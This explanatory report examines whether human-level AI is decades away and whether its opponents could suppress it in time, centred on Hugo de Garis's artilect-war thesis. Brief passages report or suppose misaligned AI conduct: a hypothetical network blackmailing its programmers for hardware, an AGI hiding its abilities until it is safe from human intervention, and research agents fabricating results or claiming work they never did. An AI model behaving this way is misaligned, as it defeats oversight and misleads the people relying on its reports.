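# How far off human-level machine intelligence is, and whether its opponents would have time to stop it

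## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level machine intelligence is AI that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some people want to stop them. In 2001 Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who designed artificial brains, argued that such machines were many decades away, so their opponents would have time to organise and strike before a dangerous one existed.

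De Garis's argument mixes a technical question, how hard human-level machine intelligence is to build and so how far off it is, with the strategic question of what the answer implies for anyone who wants to stop it in advance. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. Someone can agree with de Garis that the machines are decades away and still think a strike absurd, while someone else can think they are two years away and want a treaty at once.

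### What "human-level" covers

Most current writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and many of the competing definitions come from the companies that sell the leading models. The standard varies a good deal between them. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, require at least human level in every cognitive domain, while OpenAI's charter specifies "most economically valuable work". Writers can also define the same phrase differently. Müller and Bostrom, in an early survey of experts, used "high-level machine intelligence" for systems that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the phrase but required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than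 human workers. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists, and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, is among those who have speculated that current models have reached a kind of AGI.

The definition at the start of this section is stricter than that loose reading, since a model that writes excellent code but fails at much else doesn't meet it. It is looser than the definition in the survey by Grace and colleagues because it covers only intellectual work, so a system doesn't need hands to meet it.

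Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. It may be closer to human-level AI than the terms suggest. Levin and Maas point out that a machine able to read English at high-school level could memorise all of Wikipedia, so an AI that had only just matched people in its weakest field would already be far ahead of them in others.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output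 doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The two measures give different results when capabilities advance quickly inside a laboratory that has not yet released anything.

In this report, a "dangerous system" is the first AI that its opponents could no longer stop, whether because of its own power or its owner's. Its arrival matters more to them than that of human-level AI or superintelligence. It might come before human-level AI, if a narrower system gave one government an overwhelming military lead, or well into a slow takeoff. Forecasters seldom try to date it, and their dates for AGI or superintelligence serve as proxies.

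### Two forecasts, two events

Sarma and colleagues give an example of how forecasts of "AGI" can seem to conflict when they refer to different events. A computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a capable system will first exist, probably inside the company that made it. The economist is predicting when enough workplaces will use such systems to affect the statistics, which can take a long time. American manufacturing took two to four decades to achieve the full productivity gains of electrification. AI may spread faster, since software can be distributed over existing networks.

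The economist's date is the wrong deadline for anyone planning to stop a dangerous system, because the system is dangerous as soon as it exists. That date may still matter to the plan, though, since lost jobs and other visible effects could help turn worried people into organised opponents.

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and date narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two that recur in the debate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To date its arrival, they prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They estimate how long the excess over 1 takes to double and extend the trend, so that an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then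 9, until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. The other milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this second milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

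Neither milestone is human-level machine intelligence as defined above. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel distinguishes between the events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Careless quotation could make these look like two dates for the same event.

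### Two kinds of difficulty

"How hard" is also ambiguous, because a problem may be hard when nobody has had the necessary ideas, or when the ideas exist but the engineering is vast. Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because the science was too immature to divide into tasks. By 1942 the work could be divided, and more money could speed it up. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage of AI research a runway. At that stage, a state that spent about 0.4% of its national income, as the United States did at the peak of the Manhattan Project, might shorten a path of ten years or more to between three and a half and eight years.

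This matters for de Garis's argument because only missing ideas would give opponents time to stop a rich and determined builder. Opponents cannot depend on that delay, though. Levin and Maas allow for a case with no runway, in which one cheap discovery suddenly makes existing machines generally intelligent.

Writing in 2020, they thought the runway probably still lay ahead, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They considered a Manhattan-scale effort, about $80 billion a year for the United States, beyond the means of private firms. Sarma and colleagues now report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, so a lack of spending is no longer a reason to think the goal is remote. The spending does not prove that the ideas are in place, since a firm may spend mainly for fear that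 a competitor will get there first.

Much of the money is spent on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute appeals to regulators because it is easier to observe than ideas. But it is a crude measure, as Sarma and colleagues warn, because the same amount can produce systems of very different ability.

### Suppression, preventive and pre-emptive

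Suppression here means any effort to stop or hold back AI development, from laws and treaties to sabotage and war. The term is deliberately broad. A negotiated moratorium and an air raid have almost nothing in common legally or morally, but both take time to work and would have to succeed before human-level machine intelligence arrives.

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of American security policy, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive attacks, and the distinction also applies to suppression by force. A government attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A government attacks preventively when the threat is less immediate but growing, and it would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq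 in 2003 were both preventive. There is no sharp line between the two, but under the law a truly pre-emptive attack is an acceptable use of force in self-defence, while a preventive one usually is not.

De Garis calls the opponents of superhuman machines Terrans and the people who favour building them Cosmists. He writes in *The Artilect War* that the Terrans will have to make a "first strike" before the machines become too intelligent and powerful to defeat. Strictly, this strike would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the machines that the Terrans fear do not yet exist and nobody is about to attack with them. In his story, the Cosmists arm themselves in expectation of the strike. If they learned that it was days away and attacked first, they would be acting pre-emptively.

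The classification matters because, as RAND finds, the appeal of striking first depends on how certain the threat is as well as on the advantage gained. The Terrans might be too late if they waited for certainty, so they would have to act while the threat was still a forecast, when doubt about it was greatest and other governments were least likely to accept the justification.

### The time window

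A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. It is a home-made device, not de Garis's own. The time window is the period between the moment when opponents are able and willing to act and the arrival of a dangerous system:

time window = date of the dangerous system − date when opponents can act

Suppression can succeed only if the window is longer than the time from the first action until dangerous work has actually stopped.

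Suppose opponents will be ready in year 3 and will need 4 years, so they finish in year 7. If the dangerous system would come in year 10, the window is 7 years and they finish with 3 to spare. If it would come in year 5, the window is 2 years and they fail, however popular or well armed they are. Even a long enough window doesn't guarantee success, because a treaty may collapse or an attack may miss.

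De Garis's confidence rests on the machines' arrival being far off. A distant date does help, but the time available to stop them also depends on when their opponents organise. If the machines are 30 years away and their opponents organise only in year 29, the opponents have one year to act.

The two dates also affect each other. An impressive new system may bring the opponents' date forward by alarming the public, and the dangerous system's date forward by showing investors that the goal is close. Open preparations for suppression could make developers hurry. The date of the dangerous system has to be the date without suppression, so Lifland and colleagues' condition that nobody deliberately slows development is the right one for this purpose.

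A plan to stop the work has to last long enough as well as meet its deadline. Suppose the opponents stop all work in year 7, three years before the dangerous system would have arrived, and the ban collapses in year 12. If nothing advanced during the ban, the system arrives in year 15. The opponents met the deadline and delayed the system by five years, which is enough only if they wanted a five-year delay or could use the time to arrange something more lasting.

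### Why the median is not enough

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think a system is as likely as not to arrive. The median is a poor guide to whether a plan will be ready in time. Suppose a forecaster's median for the dangerous system is 20 years away, but they put a 15% chance on it arriving within 5 years. The plan above needs 7 years from today, so it has at least a 15% chance of failing, even though it would be ready 13 years before the median date. It would also fail if the system arrived in year 6, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to timing.

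In general, if F(t) is the probability that a dangerous system arrives within t years, a plan that needs n years fails with probability at least F(n). The median is the time at which F reaches 50%, so it enters this calculation only if n equals the median. If the forecaster moved the median from 20 years to 40 but kept the probability for the early years at 15%, the plan would be no safer.

Real forecasts have early tails of this kind. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines would be better than people at every task. The combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and even odds by 2047. Another 774 researchers were asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event. Their combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2037 and even odds only by 2116, so the change of wording moved the 10% date by 10 years and the even-odds date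 by 69.

These figures are dated and also need careful interpretation. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' individual forecasts, so a 10% chance of early arrival may reflect a minority who expected the machines very soon, rather than a small chance that every researcher accepted. That is little comfort to someone planning suppression, unless there is reason to think the minority is wrong.

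A more recent case comes from a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. But *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that he also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, that would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the debate itself, Erdil put the chance of such a loop at 10 to 20% over three years. An intelligence explosion is a closer match for a dangerous system than full automation is. If it would produce one, then by Erdil's estimate a plan that needs three years has at least a 10% chance of coming too late, even though his median for full automation is fourteen years away. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the same explosion above 50%. According to Patel, the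 two agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense on either figure.

### Five positions

De Garis expects the machines to take decades and their opponents to use the time to prepare a first strike. Others also expect a long wait, but think societies should adapt to AI as it spreads instead of suppressing it. A third group expects a dangerous system within a few years, thinks governments can still act together, and wants an agreement to slow development now. A fourth thinks nobody can know the date, so development should stop while the danger still seems far away. The last position mainly predicts that a state will sabotage or attack a rival's project if it believes the rival is close to a dangerous system.

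## De Garis: decades of difficulty give opponents time to strike first

Hugo de Garis predicts a war over intelligent machines and has spent much of his career trying to build them. He grew up in Australia, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in AI. He then spent eight years in Japan working on what he hoped would be the world's first artificial brain, a large assembly of small electronic neural networks. In 2001, when he released the version of *The Artilect War* discussed here, he led a "brain builder" group at Utah State University. By 2008 he was running a four-year project at Xiamen University in China to combine 15,000 small neural networks, on a budget of 3 million yuan.

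De Garis presented the main idea before the book, in a 1989 magazine article, *What If AI Succeeds?* He predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that researchers would need a second generation to learn how to use them in brainlike ways. He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference.

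De Garis uses the word "artilects", short for artificial intellects, for machines with trillions of trillions of times the human brain's capacity. Cosmists regard building artilects almost as a religion and will accept some risk of human extinction to do it. Terrans accept no such risk, and they reason that the only way to eliminate it is never to build the machines. De Garis also describes a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He expects the Terrans to treat them as Cosmists.

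De Garis predicts the Terran strike but does not recommend it. He calls himself a Cosmist at heart, but he speaks publicly as a Terran because he thinks people should have the chance to stop researchers like him. When he asks lecture audiences to vote, they split roughly evenly, though he had expected about nine in ten to side with the Terrans. People who come to hear a brain builder are hardly a fair sample, and he thinks most of the public will turn Terran once they are frightened.

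### The argument step by step

The first six steps in the chain below follow the 2001 book. The last comes from the 2008 paper, where de Garis makes the first strike explicit.

1. The human brain is a patchwork. Evolution kept adding new circuits to old ones over thousands of generations, and the result has no tidy plan for an engineer to recover.
2. Scientists will have to decipher it piece by piece. There are so many pieces, with such tangled connections, that the work will take many decades.
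3. Machine intelligence will therefore rise in steps, as engineers copy each newly understood piece into their latest models. There will probably be no takeoff for about 50 years, which from 2001 means until about 2050.
4. In the meantime, some machines will be clever enough to do harm but not clever enough to escape control. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or a network might blackmail its programmers for more hardware.
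5. After one such incident or a series of them, the public will turn against the machines. The United Nations will probably try to ban any that exceed a safe level of intelligence, and countries that hold out will eventually join the ban.
6. Committed builders will go underground or move to places where enforcement is lax. They may end up in a secret colony in the asteroid belt.
7. The Terrans will see that they would lose any fight against finished artilects, so they will attack the builders before the machines exist.

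The two texts don't fully agree, because the 2008 paper includes no ban. Arson and assassinations lead directly to a coup. The Terrans seize the world government, which de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists fight back, and the war kills billions. De Garis gets that figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which rise from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. The graph includes only three past wars, which is very little evidence for a forecast about a fourth.

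De Garis believes in takeoff. He argues that a machine of human intelligence would think at least a million times faster than people and could be a genius an hour later. On his account, opponents would therefore have almost no time to act once machines reach the human level, and they have time before then only because that level is hard to reach.

### How much time he thinks there is

One of his readers pointed out that the machines might develop too fast for Terrans and Cosmists to form. De Garis writes that no other question made him think as hard. His answer uses what he calls the "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth.

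De Garis expects no war between Terrans and Cosmists if the climbing time is under about five years, because the two sides won't have had time to organise. He thinks the public and governments would need 5 to 10 years to mobilise once people saw real intelligence in their household products. He estimates that the climbing time will be at least 10 years, and probably much longer, starting no earlier than 2030.

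If the climb takes ten years, the lowest of these figures, and the public takes 5 to 10 years to react, opponents would have between zero and five years left for the suppression itself. Elsewhere in the book, de Garis says that the climb will last decades and that brain builders will need at least 50 years even to begin making real achievements. Those 50 years are hard to reconcile with his prediction of a thriving brain-building industry by 2020. His confidence that the opponents will have time depends on the longer figures.

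De Garis also expects the research laboratories to be a decade or more ahead of what the public knows, which would leave opponents less time to act. If the machines take off 10 years after the first signs in the laboratory, and the public sees those signs 10 years late, people will start to react just as that happens. He wants brain builders to give early warning, as he was doing, but admits that this may not work, since people who hear warnings and see no intelligent machines learn to ignore them.

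He also expects progress to be exponential, but this supports his argument only if each doubling is slow. A machine at 1% of the human level on some scale of ability would pass that level after seven doublings, which multiply the starting figure by 128. Opponents would have 35 years if each doubling took five years, but only seven if each took one year, which is about as long as he thinks the public needs just to react. He expects doubling to be slow because he expects neuroscience to be slow.

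### Whether AI has to wait for neuroscience

De Garis expects a long wait because he explicitly assumes that engineers will base their designs on principles of the brain that neuroscientists have yet to discover. He writes that copying the brain as closely as possible is "one sure way" to human-level intelligence, but there might be other ways, including quicker ones.

In 2008 de Garis estimated the brain's processing rate at 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 10 bits per second per connection. The best supercomputers were already close to that rate but nowhere near intelligent, so speed alone was evidently not enough. He concluded that researchers also needed to know how the brain uses its circuits, and that neuroscientists would find this out once they had molecule-sized robots to explore living tissue.

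He was right that something was missing, but AI companies found much of it outside neuroscience. They built the leading systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks on text, images and code, and then on tasks whose answers a computer or a person can score. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve the score. The artificial neuron is a crude borrowing from biology, but nobody had to find out how people store memories or reason, and neuroscientists still can't explain either in detail. De Garis may well have been right that the brain is a patchwork and will take many decades to decipher, but progress in AI has not depended on deciphering it.

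De Garis made his circuits by "evolutionary engineering". He varied them at random, tested them, kept the best and repeated the process, usually without trying to understand how the winners worked. Because this method selects circuits only by their scores, they can become more complicated than anything their makers could design or follow. De Garis called this property complexity independence. Modern neural network training has it too, although it calculates how to adjust each connection instead of trying random changes. If engineers can produce intelligence without understanding it, they don't have to wait for someone else to understand it first. De Garis used complexity independence to argue that artilects would be unpredictable, but he didn't apply it to the question of when they would be built.

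In 2001 it was reasonable to doubt that blind search could reach human-level intelligence. Many of de Garis's circuits got stuck at poor scores, and he wished for a theory that would predict which ones would evolve. Lifeboat Foundation's *Rise of the Machines* makes the date depend on which route works. If AGI requires copying the mammalian brain's architecture, it must wait for tools that can read a brain connection by connection, which are probably at least a decade or two away. If designers can find a suitable network by statistical or evolutionary methods, the wait "could be surprisingly short".

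De Garis believes progress will be slow and stepwise, but he acknowledges, "This is an assumption of mine, and I may be wrong about this." If engineers needed only a few pieces of the puzzle, he writes, the machines could accelerate out of human control in seconds, and the debate between Terrans and Cosmists would become irrelevant. Neither of his cases matches what has happened so far. AI companies went ahead without the pieces, and their systems have improved in public view over several years without suddenly escaping human control.

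### His dated predictions

Many of the dates in the book and the paper have now passed or are close enough to grade.

| What de Garis expected | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A vigorous debate among intellectuals | 2000–2010 | Partly right. A small circle argued about it, and the wider debate came later. |
| Memory that stores one bit on each atom | About 2020 | Wrong. Nobody sells such a memory. |
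| Well-developed nanotechnology, with tiny robots that build atom by atom | 2020–2030 | Four years remain, and nothing like it is in use. |
| A brain-building industry | On its feet by 2010; thriving and worth over $1 trillion by 2020 | Wrong as stated. Closer, though still too early, if AI of every kind counts. |
| The first "interestingly" intelligent machines | Not before 2030 | Too late. Such machines are already in everyday use. |
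| Human-level machines | Probably not before about 2050 | Undecided, but many forecasters now expect them sooner. |
| A ban on further progress | No date; he allows for one before or after 2050 | Not yet due. |
| The Terran coup | After a world government forms, probably by mid-century | Not yet due, and no world government is forming. |
| The war | Late in the century | Not yet due. |

De Garis expected nanotechnology and atomic memory too early and intelligent machines too late, so he wasn't simply too optimistic about technology. He thought nanotechnology would give neuroscientists the tools to find the principles that engineers would then use to build intelligent machines. The machines arrived before the earlier stages were finished, as one would expect if he was wrong about how they would be developed.

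De Garis also wrongly expected armies and national laboratories to make the advances, with commerce adopting them later. Private companies now build the leading systems and pay for most of the work. His prediction of intense rivalry between the United States and China over intelligent machines has held up better. So has his description of conversation machines that start as amusing toys and improve every few years until their owners begin to ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Chatbots have developed much like this since the early 2020s, though without the brain science he thought they would need.

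De Garis still thinks humanity may face an artilect war. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises an interview with him by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. De Garis is impressed enough by current AI to treat it almost as an intellectual companion, but he doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. He remains torn between the Cosmist and Terran views. For Future Day 2026 he also discussed with Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, whether such a war is inevitable. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* introduces that conversation.

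The war de Garis predicts depends on progress being slow enough for the Terrans to organize and strike first. Faster progress should therefore make him less sure that the war will happen, as well as bringing its date forward. If explosive growth follows within five years of the first intelligent machines, the Terrans never become a force and the war he describes doesn't happen. People might still fight the machines themselves, but de Garis gives them no chance of winning.

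### What remains without the neuroscience

Without the assumption about the brain, the 50-year estimate loses its support. It could still be right, since AI may be hard for other reasons. People who now expect a long wait give quite different reasons, which the next section covers.

The prediction of alarming incidents holds up best because it requires only that people use flawed machines before anyone builds a dangerous system, which could happen by any technical route. Its weak point is the possibility, raised by Lifeboat Foundation, that an AGI with a motive to preserve itself might hide its abilities until it had secured itself against human intervention. If the most capable machine behaved well until then, it would give the Terrans no incident to rally people with.

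De Garis himself gives many of the reasons a ban would be hard to achieve. He imagines Japan refusing to sign because its living standards would fall if Korea or China went on selling smarter machines. Public pressure might halt commercial work, he says, but each government would fear that its rival was carrying on, so military research would continue in greater secrecy. He thinks the drive to build intelligent weapons will be the last to stop, if anyone can stop it at all. Yet he also thinks every country will most probably end up with an official Terran policy, and the only explanation he offers for that change is more incidents.

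He also worried that builders might evade a ban by working in their basements with nanotechnology, which would push democracies towards police-state methods. Today's most capable systems need large data centres, so for now their builders are easier to find than he feared.

### Whether the strike makes sense on his own terms

The reason for striking early doesn't depend on neuroscience either. If de Garis is right that Terrans would have at least an even chance against human Cosmists and none against hostile artilects, they should prefer to fight the humans. If artilects are closer, Terrans have a stronger motive to strike but less time to do it, since the coup he describes comes only after parties have formed and a mass movement has armed itself.

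The comparison leaves out the case in which artilects exist and do no harm. A rough calculation, not De Garis's own, shows how much that matters. Suppose that artilects, once built, would have a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping them from being built. The strike cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, which saves 400 million lives on average. A war that kills two billion people kills five times as many as the strike saves. If the risk from artilects were 50% instead, the strike would save two billion lives on average, the same number the war would kill.

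A Terran could reasonably answer that the end of the species is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because no later generations would follow. But the Terrans in the book demand zero risk, and a strike with an even chance of failure wouldn't achieve that. They would be starting a catastrophic war to partly reduce a danger that they themselves insist nobody can measure.

In de Garis's story, the Cosmists are also armed and waiting for the attack. In 2001 he considered and rejected a quick Terran victory, in which the Terrans kill a few million Cosmists before the Cosmists can organise. He argued that brain builders would be the first to see what was coming, and that both sides would have had time to prepare by the time everyone else understood it.

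That reply weakens the strategy he based on the difficulty of building the machines. If the machines are decades away, the Terrans are more likely to be ready in time but no more likely to win, because the Cosmists have those decades too. A strike would work best early, while the builders are few and undefended, but at that stage hardly anyone believes in the danger. By the time millions of people are frightened enough to support an attack, the builders have money, weapons and perhaps a government behind them.

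De Garis doesn't expect the Terrans, who oppose building such machines, to win for good. Even if they wiped out the Cosmists and suppressed all further work more harshly than before, he thinks a hidden minority would hold on to the goal and set up another secret society a few decades later, having learned from the first one's mistakes. He writes that there might be several such rounds "until eventually the Cosmists win."

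## Decades away, so adapt rather than suppress

De Garis expected a long wait because he thought engineers would first have to decipher the brain. People who now expect a long wait point instead to what current AI systems still do badly, how long experiments take, and how slowly firms and governments change. They think this time will let societies adjust, whereas de Garis thought it would let the opponents of intelligent machines arm themselves.

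### Three versions of the long wait

Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, used to expect a longer wait. In April 2025, while launching a company to automate all work, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was another three decades away. According to Metacast's listing for the interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20%.

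Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation combines two very different futures. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early explosion that would bring full automation well before 2040. For the overall chance by 2040 to be 50%, the other 80% of cases must contribute 30 percentage points, so the chance in those cases is 30/80, or about 38%. If no explosion comes soon, Erdil's figures imply a longer wait than his median suggests.

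Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They give no date for human-level machine intelligence, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had adopted their view for that reason might have misunderstood it.

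Yann LeCun thinks large language models, today's leading AI systems, are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. He is building "world models" instead, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. If he is right, human-level AI needs an invention that nobody has yet made work. That would explain a long wait but wouldn't guarantee one, since the invention could come at any time.

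### Skills that come easily to people

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play a good game of draughts long before they could see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they aren't especially good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

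LeCun used a version of this argument in November 2026, after a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

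The jibe applies to the general-purpose model that helped with the proof, but not to AI as a whole. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. The cars still took more than two decades to develop, because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions and collect slightly better data for the next improvement.

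Erdil expects part of the remaining gap to close soon. He told Patel that by next year AI should be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those are modest skills by human standards, but if he is right, machines will have them 13 years before his median date for full automation.

Moravec's paradox is a better reason to think that automating all work will be slow than to think that dangerous systems are far off, because a system could do AI research or break into computer networks without being able to lay a brick.

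### Learning on the job

A new employee is often of little use for the first few months and then becomes hard to replace. Current models can consult notes and earlier messages, but they don't build up skill over months on a job as a person would. Patel focused on this limitation in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site, and called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in its subtitle. That November the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told him that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

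Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so no model can read it. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive records with an AI company, and privacy law sometimes forbids sharing them. AI developers may therefore have to learn each trade, and sometimes each firm, separately.

Much of this still holds. Patel said in late November 2026 that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but couldn't be his video editor. People now disagree about how long the weakness will last. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects it to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI systems do the AI research, because finding a better way to learn is itself a research problem. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one breakthrough would be enough. They note that models already learn efficiently from a few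 examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

### Scored problems and whole occupations

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could prepare a legal filing, which has no single correct answer and about which good lawyers disagree. Forecasts can also rely on easily scored tasks. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the site defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which a machine could answer without being able to do anyone's job.

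Progress has made part of this argument outdated. Mathematicians had failed for more than a century to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof can't be attributed merely to skill at taking exams. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

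Scientific research is a good test of what remains before AI reaches human level, because only some of it comes with a score. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave AI agents 100 problems from 23 scientific fields, each with a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. Two of the four agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the established expert solution on 86% and 81% of the problems. On average they passed the experts within two hours, mostly by adapting or combining the field's existing methods.

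Agents did far worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good result. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents a published paper and a direction for further work, and asked them to write the next paper. The directions came from the unpublished work of scientists at American national laboratories, who also listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all of them, and 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its records.

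Kapoor's team tried a method it calls shadow evaluation, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes. The team took the research questions behind two papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the system's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

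Two papers are a tiny sample, and their authors may be hard to please on their own subject, so the details matter more than the marks. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when a method failed, it narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little rather than going back. It finished with much of its time and computing credit unused.

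According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil once expected a wait of 30 to 35 years or more because he thought agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world, was a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Working for days at a time used to be a large part of that problem. Kapoor's system could do this, but it still lacked the judgement to know when to give up on an idea.

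Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between tasks that a computer can score and open-ended ones is widening. They plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which is necessary because some experts partly blamed the software around the model for the failure. Opus 4.8 is also older than the Opus 5.5 in Xuan's test, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

### Experiments and compute

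AI experiments can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks, and more or better researchers don't make the chips run faster. This is central to Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo over what he calls a software-only singularity. In that scenario the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems keep finding better ways to use both, and each improvement helps them find the next. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it will.

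A simple formula shows what is at stake, though it is an illustration and not Erdil's own. Let f be the share of research time spent waiting for experiments, and suppose AI makes everything else s times faster. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If experiments take up a quarter of research time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, research speeds up about threefold. Even if the rest took no time, the speedup could not exceed fourfold. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup, which would require experiments to take up no more than 5% of research time.

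The formula treats the experiments as fixed, and people who expect an explosion would object to that because a better researcher learns more from each experiment, runs smaller ones and skips those that won't work. The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether AI can do the same on a large scale. Early results aren't impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But this was one technique, chosen after people had shown that it worked, and most human researchers who started from the same point would probably fall short of it too.

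Lack of compute doesn't seem to explain these failures, because Kapoor's system left much of its allowance unused. Poor judgement currently limits open-ended research more than a shortage of chips does. Erdil's limit will matter more if that judgement improves, so it is a reason to doubt that good AI researchers would set off an explosion, but hardly a reason to think they are decades away.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another doubt, citing an analysis of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while they concentrated on other methods. A large number of machine-written papers might make this worse. But the same history shows that a field can go years without properly trying a good idea, so an untiring machine with no reputation to protect might find many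 others.

### Slow adoption

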